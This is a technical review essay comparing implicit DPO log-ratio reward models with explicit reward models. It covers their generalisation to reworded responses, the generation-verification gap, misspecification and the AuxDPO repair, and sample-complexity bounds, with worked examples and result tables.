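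*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that DPO's objective stayed aligned with improvement on out-of-distribution data throughout training, and suggests that learning from rejected responses helps on unseen prompts. This is related evidence about the policies that DPO trains, but the paper didn't measure how accurately the implicit rewards rank responses.

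Razin and colleagues consider unseen responses the more realistic case, and they are right that whole responses almost never recur in open-ended chat. But a new chat response consists mostly of tokens that occurred in the training data, so ordinary use lies between the cases the two theorems cover. The implicit model should therefore do better as the training data cover more of the words it has to judge, which fits the smaller gap that Lin and colleagues found with a much larger training set. Where answers come from a short fixed list, such as "safe" and "unsafe", Im and Li's result is more relevant.

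The same reasoning explains why generative reward models behave like explicit ones. They always score the same token, "Yes", so every test item is, in effect, a new prompt with a familiar answer. Razin and colleagues also derived the training dynamics of generative reward models, again with fixed representations. The coefficient on the similarity between the unseen response and the chosen one ranges from 0 to 2, so similarity to a chosen response can never lower the score. The corresponding coefficient for the rejected response ranges from −2 to 1, so similarity to a rejected response can occasionally raise the score. This makes the match with the explicit model close but not perfect.

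### When the backbone learns too

The perfect tie between unseen tokens depends on freezing the backbone. In practice, training on "yes" and "no" also changes $h_x$, the representation of the prompt, and that affects the probability of every word. The difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" grows fastest when $h_x$ moves in the direction $U_{\text{yes}} - U_{\text{no}}$. A small move in that direction changes the logit of any other word $w$ in proportion to

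$$\big\langle U_w,\; U_{\text{yes}} - U_{\text{no}}\big\rangle.$$

If words with similar meanings have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, this raises the logit of "sure" and lowers that of "never". If the rows were the same pairs of numbers as the representations in the explicit example, the two logits would change by +1.8 and −1.8, as the explicit scores did. An implicit model with a trainable backbone can therefore learn to rank words that never appeared in a training response, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it.

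Razin and colleagues acknowledge that full training adds terms to both formulas. They leave them out because the terms depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. They argue from their experiments that the terms don't matter much, since the implicit models still did badly on reworded responses when all the parameters were trainable.

That argument is strong for the Persona data, where the implicit models ranked almost every paraphrased pair wrongly despite having a trainable backbone. On the paraphrased UltraFeedback responses, the implicit models scored somewhat above chance, so some of what they learned carried over to new wording. This could have come from the backbone or from words that the paraphrases share with the training data, and we can't determine which from accuracy alone.

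Training an implicit model with a frozen unembedding matrix and a trainable backbone would help separate the two effects. Freezing the matrix would prevent the token-specific row updates behind $\rho$, so if the model still failed on paraphrases, something else would have to be the cause.

### How accuracy can fall below 50%

Theorem 2 predicts ties on unseen tokens, and a tie counts as 50% accuracy, but the implicit models in the Persona experiment scored about 2% on paraphrases. The formula for $\rho$ implies two ways that longer responses can produce accuracy this low.

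One is that paraphrases may share tokens with the wrong training responses, as happened with the opening word "My" in the Persona replies. The first word of any reply follows the prompt alone, so the one-token rule applies to it. When the chosen reply begins with "In" and the rejected one with "My", a step changes the gap between "My", which opens the agreeing paraphrases, and "I", which opens the disagreeing ones, by

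$$\big\langle e_{\text{My}} - e_{\text{I}},\; e_{\text{In}} - e_{\text{My}}\big\rangle = -1$$

times the similarity of the prompts. Every such step moves the first word of the paraphrases towards the wrong ranking. The word "I" does occur later in the other two rejected replies ("Considering the statement, I say no"), which should lower it somewhat as well. But it appears there after different text, so the effect on "I" as a first word is probably weaker.

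The second way doesn't require shared tokens. In the four-word example, the extra penalty on "sure" cancelled because "yes" and "no" followed the same text. In longer replies, the chosen and rejected words usually follow different text, and the model may predict different next words. Suppose the chosen reply opens in a way that makes agreement likely and the rejected reply opens in a way that makes disagreement likely, as in the next table. Suppose also that all four words are equally likely in the new reply, and that the new reply's context is equally similar to both training contexts.

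| Word | Probability after the chosen opening | Probability after the rejected opening | Change in log-probability in the new reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.6 |
| sure (unseen) | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| no (rejected) | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| never (unseen) | 0.0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |

Making "yes" more likely after the chosen opening lowers the probability of its main competitor, "sure", while making "no" less likely after the rejected opening raises the probability of its main competitor, "never". After this step, the implicit model prefers "never" to "sure", so its accuracy on that pair is 0% rather than 50%. These probabilities are invented, and we don't know how uneven the real ones were in the Persona experiment.

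In either case, a small but consistent effect in the wrong direction is enough to make the ranking wrong, because the unseen responses start out tied. With so few different paraphrases, the same effect can determine the ranking of nearly every test pair.

Accuracy also can't show whether the agreeing paraphrases lost score or the disagreeing ones gained it. Finding out would require tracking their log-probabilities during training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, adapted from work by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland. It tracks how preference training changes the likelihood of a fixed set of response variants, including unrelated and corrupted text, that are never used as training targets. Applying it to paraphrases of chosen and rejected responses would test the sign reversal directly.

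### What the analysis implies for new domains

The formula for the explicit reward guarantees little about accuracy outside the training domain. After training on chat, the head points in the direction that separates good chat answers from bad ones. It will rank two mathematical solutions correctly only if their representations differ in the same way along that direction. If what makes a solution correct has little to do with what makes a chat answer good, the ranking will depend on incidental features of the solutions, and accuracy can take any value, even below 50%.

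The implicit formula gives little reason to expect accurate rewards on code either. If two programs differ in only one token, the terms for all the tokens before it are the same and cancel. The difference in reward then depends on how chat training changed the relative probability of the two alternatives, and of the tokens after them. Chat data contain few contexts that resemble the inside of a program, and the formula doesn't require the change to favour the correct token.

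Razin and colleagues concluded from this that explicit models should have no particular advantage under a domain shift, and their results are consistent with that. But on code the implicit models did better than the explicit ones, whether they were trained on chat or mathematics. The analysis doesn't predict this advantage, and they accept that other factors probably influence how both kinds of model generalise. Sensitivity to tokens is therefore a good candidate for explaining why implicit models do worse on reworded responses, but it isn't enough to explain their gains on code.

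### Rewards for individual tokens

Some training methods use the log-ratio of each token as a separate reward for that token. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) calls these methods implicit process reward models. They are attractive because training can assign credit to individual tokens from a judgement of the final outcome alone, so humans don't have to annotate the steps. Citing recent theoretical analysis, the paper warns that such rewards can fit the training data as well as explicit ones but often generalise poorly. It adds that unpredictable users make the problem worse in multi-turn conversations.

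The formula for $\rho$ gives a reason to expect more errors in rewards for single tokens than in scores for whole responses. A whole response's score adds up the changes for all its tokens, so gains on words that also occurred in chosen responses can offset a loss on one synonym. A single token's reward has no other tokens to offset its errors. An implicit model could therefore rank two complete responses correctly and still penalise the word that makes one of them better.

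## Whether the implicit model suffers from having to generate

The language model inside an implicit reward model can also write responses, but this doesn't by itself explain the reward model's lower accuracy. Several researchers think it does, because solving a problem is often harder than checking a solution, so a model that has to learn both should be less accurate than an explicit model, which only has to check. Razin and colleagues rule out this simple version of the explanation with a proof and an experiment in which an implicit model checked solutions accurately but couldn't write a single one. A subtler version, about how much data each kind of model needs, may still explain why DPO often produces worse policies than reinforcement learning does.

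### Why generation might matter

The generation–verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a correct response and recognising one. Sudoku has a large gap because a puzzle may take an hour to solve, but the solution takes a minute to check.

The log-ratio reward links the two abilities. Rearranging its definition gives

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}.$$

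At $\beta = 0.1$, an implicit model that raises the reward of a correct solution from 0 to 0.5 also becomes about 148 times as likely to write it. An explicit model's reward is not tied to the probability of writing the solution, because its head produces only a score.

Lin and colleagues credit a 2024 paper on RLHF by Dong and colleagues with the conjecture that generating preferred responses is harder than learning to tell responses apart. Razin and colleagues also see a hint of it in 2024 work by Singhal and colleagues, which used a separate discriminator to guide DPO.

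The most developed version comes from Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), who set out to explain why policies trained by reinforcement learning usually beat DPO policies, although both learn from the same human preferences. Sampling more responses from the policy can't add information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also proves that both methods produce the same policy if the reward models and the policies can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

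Their explanation is that the reward function is often simpler than the policy that maximises it, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. RLHF first learns a simple reward function and then looks for the policy that is optimal for it. DPO searches among all policies, including those that are optimal only for complicated reward functions.

This raises an obvious objection. Every DPO policy corresponds to a reward function, so why can't DPO learn the simple one just as easily? The answer of Swamy and colleagues builds on the token-by-token derivation of DPO by Rafailov and colleagues. Leaving out the reference model and setting $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy's logit for a next token $a$ after the text $s$ is, up to a constant,

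$$Q(s,a) = \ln \sum_{y \text{ starting with } s,a} e^{r(y)}.$$

The sum covers every response that begins with this text and token. To set the logit correctly, the model has to predict how good all the possible endings are. A rule such as "the summary must mention the main event" may be simple to apply to a finished summary, but predicting how well each half-written summary will satisfy it is much more complicated. DPO has to learn to make these predictions directly from the preference pairs.

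### Tests on summaries

Swamy and colleagues tested their account on the Reddit summarisation task, with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained all the policies with DPO's loss, so that the choice of optimiser couldn't explain any difference between the offline and online ones. The offline policies learned from the human preference pairs. For the online policies, a language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, an explicit reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair.

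The online policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4o, were roughly 10 to 12 points higher, whatever share of the human data the group used. Online training also improved policies already trained with offline DPO, even though the explicit reward model had learned from the same human pairs. The number of prompts doesn't seem to be the reason, since nearly tripling it for online training barely helped.

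Swamy and colleagues then compared the reward models directly on held-out human preference pairs. The explicit model did best, followed by a "local" model that scored a response by its log-probability without a reference, and then the log-ratio model. The order was the same when each model picked the best of $N$ sampled summaries and $N$ was large. The local model did worse than the explicit one despite having no reference model, so the reference model can't fully explain the log-ratio model's worse results. They think the remaining gap arises because a policy is harder to learn than a simple reward.

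However, the training settings favoured the explicit model. It had a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶ and batches of 64 pairs, against 3×10⁻⁷ and 128 for DPO, so in one pass over the data it took twice as many steps at ten times the learning rate. The group chose the low rate for DPO because it gave much better policies, but that rate may not be the best for ranking responses. Part of the gap could therefore come from undertraining the implicit model.

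To test the role of the generation–verification gap, they varied the task in ways that should change it:

- **Smaller and larger judges.** An explicit reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries nearly as good as those picked by one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries takes little capacity.
- **Two-word summaries.** When a response is only two words long, there is little to plan, so writing should be about as easy as judging. Online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
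- **Word overlap as the reward.** ROUGE-L measures how many words of a human summary appear, in order, in the machine's summary. A judge of ROUGE-L has to know the human summary, and a model that knows it can simply write it out. Online training brought no improvement here. A second pass of offline DPO still helped slightly, so the policy had not yet reached its ceiling.

These last two results match a risky prediction of the account, so they give it some support. But both concern policies, and the group didn't report whether the explicit reward model also lost its lead in accuracy on these tasks, which would have tested the explanation for reward models directly.

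The ROUGE-L result also fits the explanation based on wording. ROUGE-L rewards exact word matches, so a reward model for this task should depend on particular tokens, and an explicit model gains nothing by treating synonyms alike.

### Removing the softmax

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, applies the idea more directly to reward models. It argues that writing good answers is generally harder than telling good answers from bad ones, and that DPO generalises less well because it learns the harder task. It also claims that DPO's objective needs a larger model to fit it well. It attributes this partly to DPO's use of individual token probabilities, because a large vocabulary with many rare tokens makes learning inefficient.

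Both kinds of model fitted the training pairs almost perfectly, so difficulty in fitting the data can't explain the gap that Razin and colleagues found on chat. Capacity might matter more for small models trained on large datasets.

The workshop paper's remedy is to remove the log-softmax from DPO's formula. In its simplest form, the score then becomes a sum of differences between raw logits $z$:

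$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_k \big[z_\theta(y_k\,|\,x,y_{<k}) - z_{\text{ref}}(y_k\,|\,x,y_{<k})\big].$$

The paper reports that the change makes the implicit reward model more effective and suggests using it in PRIME, a training method that relies on implicit rewards. The abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement.

An improvement would be consistent with the generation account, because the change lets a response's reward rise without the model becoming more likely to write it. Adding the same amount to every logit raises the response's score but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

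But the same change also affects how the model treats synonyms. With fixed hidden representations, the coefficient $\rho$ from the gradient analysis loses its last three terms and becomes 1 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. This removes the negative terms that penalised synonyms, so a better score after this repair would be consistent with both explanations.

The repair wouldn't break the ties between unseen tokens in Theorem 2, where the softmax's normalising term cancels anyway.

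### Theorem 1: judging without generating

Razin and colleagues consider tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if, for every prompt, it scores each correct response at least $\delta$ higher than each incorrect one. Such a model has perfect ranking accuracy on any set of pairs that each contain one correct and one incorrect response.

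Write $\mathcal{C}(x)$ for the set of correct responses to $x$. Theorem 1 states that an implicit model can be a verifier with margin $\delta$ even if its language model $\pi$ satisfies

$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x)\,|\,x) \;\le\; e^{\delta/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x)\,|\,x).$$

So the probability of writing a correct response need not grow by more than a constant factor. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148.

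The proof constructs the model from the reference model by multiplying the probability of every correct response by $M = e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect ones alone, and dividing everything by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. The log-ratio reward is then $\delta - \beta \ln Z$ for every correct response and $-\beta \ln Z$ for every incorrect one, a difference of exactly $\delta$. Since $Z$ is greater than 1, no correct response becomes more than $M$ times as likely as it was under the reference model.

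Suppose the only correct response is a six-digit code, and the reference model gives every code equal probability. After the construction with $M = 148$, the model ranks the right code above all the wrong ones but generates it only about once in 6,700 attempts. The probability of the right first digit barely changes, from 10% to 10.01%. Almost all the reward comes from the end of the code. If the first five digits are right, the probability of the right sixth digit rises from 10% to 94%.

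This example partly answers the argument about forecasts. While the reference model's chance of finishing correctly is far below $1/M$, the forecast hardly affects the token probabilities, so the implicit model doesn't need a good forecast and only has to recognise a correct response once it is nearly complete. The answer is weaker for summaries, because a language model already writes acceptable ones quite often, so the forecasts matter from the first few words.

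A corollary extends the result to problems of growing size. Razin and colleagues call a model an efficient generator if its chance of responding correctly shrinks no faster than the inverse of a polynomial in the prompt's length, so that a reasonable number of attempts should produce a correct response. If the reference model isn't an efficient generator, an implicit model can be a verifier with any fixed margin and still not be an efficient generator.

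### What the bound says at small β

The factor in the theorem depends on $\delta/\beta$ and becomes very large at the small values of β that researchers often use. The margin in the table is fixed at 0.5, which corresponds to a predicted preference of only 62%.

| β | Where it appears | Factor $e^{0.5/\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Default in *Direct Preference Optimization* | 148 |
| 0.05 | Swamy and colleagues, summaries | 22,000 |
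| 0.03 | Lin and colleagues, chat | 17 million |
| 0.01 | Razin and colleagues, chat | 5×10²¹ |

A bound on a probability is uninformative once it exceeds 1. At β = 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 unless the reference model's chance of a correct response is below about 2×10⁻²². At this β, the constructed model in the six-digit code example would write the right code almost every time.

No cleverer construction avoids this. In any verifier with margin $\delta$, the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is at least $M$ times as large for every correct response as for every incorrect one. If $p$ is the reference model's probability of a correct response and $q$ the tuned model's, adding up the probabilities on each side gives

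$$\frac{q}{1-q} \;\ge\; M\, \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The odds of writing a correct response must therefore grow by at least a factor of $M$. So the generation account is right about one kind of implicit model, one that separates all correct responses from all incorrect ones by a margin that is wide relative to β. Such a model must be a good generator unless the reference model had almost no chance of writing a correct response.

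The corollary remains true, because multiplying by a constant cannot offset a probability that shrinks fast enough, but the problems may have to be large. One example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. If a graph with $n$ vertices has exactly one such cycle, then $2n$ of the $n!$ orderings of the vertices describe it, since the route can start anywhere and run in either direction. For a reference model that writes random orderings, a factor of 148 gives a meaningful bound for graphs with 7 or more vertices, while a factor of $e^{50}$ requires at least 24.

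Ranking accuracy doesn't require a wide margin, however. At β = 0.01, a margin of 0.01 requires the probability ratio between the two responses to differ from the reference model's by a factor of only about 2.7. A perfect ranker can therefore generate text almost exactly as its reference model does, even at small β.

Real preference data also don't compare every correct response with every incorrect one. A model can rank every pair in a dataset correctly and by a wide margin, yet still shift probability to incorrect responses outside those pairs. DPO often widens the margin without teaching the model to generate the chosen responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that when the model had first been trained on example responses, DPO lowered the rewards of both chosen and rejected responses while the margin between them grew. *3D-Properties* (2024) describes a sharp fall in the likelihood of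 rejected responses and a dispersion effect on unseen responses.

### Hamiltonian cycles

The theorem proves that a suitable model exists, assuming that a language model can represent it, but doesn't guarantee that training on preference pairs will find it. Razin and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles. Checking a proposed cycle only requires confirming that an edge connects each vertex to the next and the last to the first. No known method efficiently finds a cycle in every graph that has one, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

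Each prompt described a graph with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen and rejected responses were both orderings of its vertices, but only the chosen one formed a cycle. The group trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B, with three seeds.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

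The implicit models couldn't generate a correct cycle even for the training graphs, although the chosen responses in training were correct cycles. They still recognised cycles in new graphs about as well as the explicit models did, with a lead of only 1.3 points and standard deviations across seeds of up to 0.8 points. Ordinary training can therefore produce an accurate implicit verifier that can't generate correct cycles, which the theorem alone doesn't show.

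The experiment still covers only one synthetic task and one small language model, and the task suits the log-ratio reward unusually well. An ordering fails if any two consecutive vertices have no edge between them, and a model can detect this at the second one. An implicit model could therefore verify cycles just by lowering the probability of any vertex that has no edge from the previous one. It wouldn't need to predict whether the route can still be completed, which is what makes generation hard.

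Many judgements can't be divided up like this. It may become clear only at the end whether a summary leaves out the main point or a proof covers every case. A harder test for the implicit model would use a task where each step looks acceptable and the error is visible only in the complete response.

### Reward accuracy and finished policies

In two controlled experiments by Razin and colleagues, the implicit model's accuracy deficit was small where writing is much harder than judging and large where the two are equally easy. If the need to generate caused the deficit, the pattern should be the opposite.

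| Task | Writing a correct response | Explicit accuracy (%) | Implicit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased replies that agree or disagree | Trivial | 100 | About 2 |
| Hamiltonian cycles | Very hard | 98.0 | 99.3 |

The implicit models failed almost completely when agreement with a statement was phrased in new words, even though agreeing takes no planning. This is stronger evidence than Theorem 1 against the idea that the implicit model suffers from having to generate, because it shows that the model can fail where generating is easy.

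Results from mathematics, where solving is usually harder than checking, support the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) used reward models to choose among several sampled solutions. An implicit reward model trained with DPO raised average accuracy to 50.4%, compared with 49.1% for the best open-source alternatives and about 48% for the paper's own implementation of Math-Shepherd, an established method for scoring the steps of a solution. The models also differ in their training data and labels, so a lead of 1 or 2 points shows only that an implicit model can be competitive on such a task.

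The sample-size explanation is harder to dismiss. Theorem 1 doesn't cover how many preference pairs an implicit model needs to rank well, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that a policy takes more data to learn than a simple reward. They expect the difference to vanish with unlimited data. Under the token explanation, more data should also narrow the gap. One could separate the two explanations by adding training pairs while restricting their vocabulary. If the implicit model still caught up with the explicit model on paraphrases, unfamiliar wording couldn't have been the main cause of the gap.

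The difficulty of generation is a more natural explanation for how finished policies perform, since a policy has to write its own responses. Razin and colleagues accept that it may explain why DPO policies do worse than those trained with RLHF, and reject it only as an explanation for the gap in ranking accuracy. They suggest that DPO's reliance on particular tokens could be another cause. The experiments on summaries don't distinguish between these causes. Online training depends on the explicit model's rankings of new summaries, so more accurate rankings would help it whatever the reason for their accuracy.

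## What a log-ratio reward cannot represent or learn from the data

The proof that a log-ratio reward can match any explicit reward assumes a language model that can give any response any probability. Real models can't, because their parameters tie the probabilities of many responses together. As a result, they can learn a log-ratio reward that puts some pairs in the wrong order, even with unlimited data. But an explicit reward model with the same limits can fail in the same way. Some known problems with DPO also affect only what the policy writes, not how well its log-ratio ranks responses.

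### Why the rewards can't all rise

If we divide a log-ratio reward by β and take the exponential, we get back the ratio of two probabilities. The average of this ratio over the reference model's own responses is always 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\Big[e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\Big] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) = 1.$$

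This normalisation constraint holds for every prompt at every stage of training, and it is the reason why log-ratio rewards can't all be positive.

As the first section explained, the constraint does not limit how an unrestricted model can rank responses to a prompt, because subtracting the same amount from every score for that prompt leaves their order unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar argument for single tokens. The value of a text is roughly the reward the policy can still expect after it. Under the optimal policy, a token's log-ratio reward equals its true reward plus the change in value when the token is added. When we sum these rewards over a response, the changes in value cancel except for a constant that depends only on the prompt.

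The constraint also barely limits the reward of any one long response. In the first section's worked pair, the chosen response had a log-probability of −45 under the reference model and a reward of 0.3 at β = 0.1. If its reward rose to 4.0, its probability would still be only $e^{-5}$, so all other responses together would lose less than 1% of their probability.

The constraint can do harm when the model isn't free to choose which probabilities to change. Suppose that responses have two words and only the second affects the reward, which is 2 for one good word and 0 for any other, with β = 1. The reference model gives the good word a probability of 0.5 after the first word A and 0.1 after B. If the model learns the right difference of 2 between the log-ratios of the good word and the others after each first word, the good word's log-ratio is 0.57 after A and 1.51 after B, because the probability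 of an already likely word can't rise by as large a factor.

For the two good responses to score the same, the model must also raise the log-ratio of A above that of B by 0.94, although A is no better than B. An unrestricted model can do this, but a model that can't adjust its first-word probabilities will score one good response well above the other, and would get the order wrong if the response starting with A were slightly better. An explicit model only has to identify the second word, so in this case the log-ratio form itself lowers ranking accuracy.

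### Fitting a reward that the model can't express

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analysed what DPO learns when no setting of the model's parameters gives the true reward $r^*$. They assume unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley–Terry rule. DPO then finds the reward function that solves

$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d\big(p^*_{x,y,y'}\,\|\,p^{\,r}_{x,y,y'}\big),$$

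where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of log-ratio rewards that the model can express and $n$ is the number of times each pair occurs in the data. The function $d$ is the KL divergence between the true probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ and the probability that $r$ predicts.

If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to fit some pairs less well to fit others better, and it gives more weight to the pairs that occur most often. More data in the same proportions won't change the result.

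Their smallest example has three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. With β = 1, the log-ratio rewards are θ, −θ and 0, each minus the same constant. Response 3 therefore always scores between the other two, but the true order puts response 1 in the middle, so no value of θ ranks all three pairs correctly.

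Under the true rewards, response 2 beats response 1 in 73% of comparisons, response 1 beats response 3 in 73%, and response 2 beats response 3 in 88%. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$n_{13}\big[\sigma(\theta) - 0.73\big] = 2\,n_{12}\big[\sigma(-2\theta) - 0.73\big] + n_{23}\big[\sigma(-\theta) - 0.88\big].$$

Comparisons between responses 1 and 3 pull θ up, and the other comparisons pull it down. The table shows the solution for two sets of counts.

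| Counts $n_{12}$, $n_{23}$, $n_{13}$ | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Average true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | All tied |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 1 of 3 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 2 of 3 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO makes the best response the least likely, and the policy ends up worse than before training. As a reward model, the trained policy orders only one of the three pairs correctly. An in-distribution test would hide this, because that pair makes up 50 of the 60 comparisons and accuracy would be 83%. In a talk on *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan added that there is generally no way to predict whether a given dataset will lead to a good or a bad outcome.

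DPO can also make the policy worse while ranking most pairs correctly. Suppose we keep the balanced counts but start from a reference model with θ = 2, which gives response 1 a probability of 0.87. DPO learns the same reward differences and still ranks two of the three pairs correctly. But the average true reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87, because most of the probability that response 1 loses goes to the worthless response 3.

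This result predicts lower ranking accuracy, but it does not predict that explicit models do better. An explicit model whose scores had to take the form $w$, $-w$ and 0 would make the same errors on the same data. When Gopalan and colleagues compare DPO with RLHF, they assume that the explicit reward model has already learned the true reward. In the matched experiments, both kinds of reward model start from the same language model, so both are restricted, though not in identical ways.

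This kind of misfit may also matter little for large models, since both types of reward model fitted nearly all the training pairs in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. The models' errors were on pairs that never occurred in training. Those pairs have a count of zero and drop out of the sum, so the formula doesn't determine how a model ranks them.

### AuxDPO

To repair the policy, Gopalan and colleagues use the fact that only part of the reward affects a restricted policy. They consider the case where a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. In that case, adding $\delta(y)$ to each response's reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the average of $\delta(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the reference model's responses is zero.

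In the three-response example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so this condition holds whenever responses 1 and 2 get the same $\delta$. The true reward therefore splits into two parts:

$$(1,\,2,\,0) = -0.5\,(1,\,-1,\,0) + (1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The policy can express the part on the left with θ = −0.5, and the other part has no effect on which θ is best. Their method, AuxDPO, gives every training response its own trainable offset $\delta$ and minimises

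$$-\ln\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-) + \delta^+ - \delta^-\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, plus a penalty that keeps the average of $\delta\,\nabla\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}$ near zero. In the example, the offsets absorb the part that the policy can't express, and AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.5 whatever the counts. The average true reward rises to 1.20.

Even with AuxDPO, the log-ratio is not a complete reward. At θ = −0.5, it still ranks response 3 above response 1. The offsets would correct this ranking, but they exist only for training responses, so they can't help rank new ones.

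The theory may also not fully explain how AuxDPO works on large models. A language model has far more parameters than there are training responses. If the gradients of those responses are linearly independent, which seems likely, the average is exactly zero only when every offset is zero, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. But the penalty only discourages a nonzero average, so in practice the offsets may act partly as slack that lets the model avoid fitting difficult pairs.

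Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on three language models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on RewardBench 2, relative to each model before preference training.

| Model | DPO, trained on the benchmark | AuxDPO, trained on the benchmark | DPO, trained on UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
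| Qwen3 0.6B | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

The first two columns of results come from training on 80% of the benchmark and testing on the rest. AuxDPO did better than DPO in every row, with larger gains after training on different data. It also did better when Llama 3.1 8B was tested on MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, and after training on UltraFeedback it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

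The accuracies in the table measure how often the tuned model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This comparison doesn't divide by the reference model's probabilities, so it doesn't measure how accurately the log-ratio ranks the pairs. The experiments also include no explicit reward models, so they don't show whether AuxDPO narrows the gap between implicit and explicit ones.

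### When the reward is simpler than the policy

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, asked when DPO and RLHF should produce equally good policies. They first assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so that only the limits of the models could cause a difference.

| | The policy model can represent the optimal policy | It can't |
|---|---|---|
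| **The explicit model can represent the true reward** | DPO and RLHF are equally good | RLHF is at least as good |
| **It can't** | DPO is at least as good | Either can be better |

If the explicit and implicit reward models can represent exactly the same rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO and RLHF produce equally good policies even when neither model can represent the true reward. This supports the point about the three-response example, that a restriction hurts one kind of reward model more than the other only if it restricts that kind more.

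These comparisons predict the quality of policies, and the results of a test with GPT-2 Large matched the predictions. RLHF did better than DPO when the researchers froze the first half of the policy's layers, and worse when they restricted the explicit reward model instead.

Shi and colleagues also predict that the reward models themselves will differ when data is limited. Their analysis restates, in a form that can be proved, Swamy and colleagues' argument that an implicit model has to forecast the value of each unfinished text.

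In the proof, responses have two tokens, and each token's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. For the first token, only $k$ of the weights are nonzero. An explicit model can use this sparsity by searching only for solutions with few nonzero weights. The implicit model must also include the value of the possible second tokens in its first-token weights, which makes most of those weights nonzero.

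The error in the next table is the average squared error in the reward difference between the two responses in a pair, for a dataset of $n$ pairs. The rates leave out constant factors.

| Reward model | Method of estimation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | At most $k$ non-zero weights allowed | At most $k \ln d / n$ |
| Explicit | Penalty on the size of the weights | At most $\sqrt{k \ln d / n}$ |
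| Implicit | Any | At least $d/n$ |

The advantage may be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the weights in a reward model's head were enough. With 4,096 features, a common size for an 8-billion-parameter model, $d$ is then only 1.6 to 2.9 times $k \ln d$.

The lower bound for the implicit model also requires $n$ to be at least about $d^2$. With that much data, $\sqrt{k \ln d/n}$ is larger than $d/n$, so the guarantee for the penalty method is no better than what the implicit model can achieve. The advantage is therefore proven only for the method that limits the number of non-zero weights, which is impractical to compute for large models. Developers normally use neither method to train explicit reward models.

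The models in the proof are unusual too. The explicit model adds up a score for every position, using separate weights for each, whereas a standard one computes its score from a single vector at the end. The implicit model computes features of the text with each candidate token attached, so two synonyms could share all their features. Shi and colleagues point out that this differs from the unembedding matrix in Razin and colleagues' analysis. The proof therefore describes a possible disadvantage of implicit models that is unrelated to sensitivity to wording. It doesn't cover responses of three or more tokens, although Shi and colleagues expect the same effect there. They find no difference in how much data the two kinds of model need when one feature vector describes the whole response, as in many earlier analyses.

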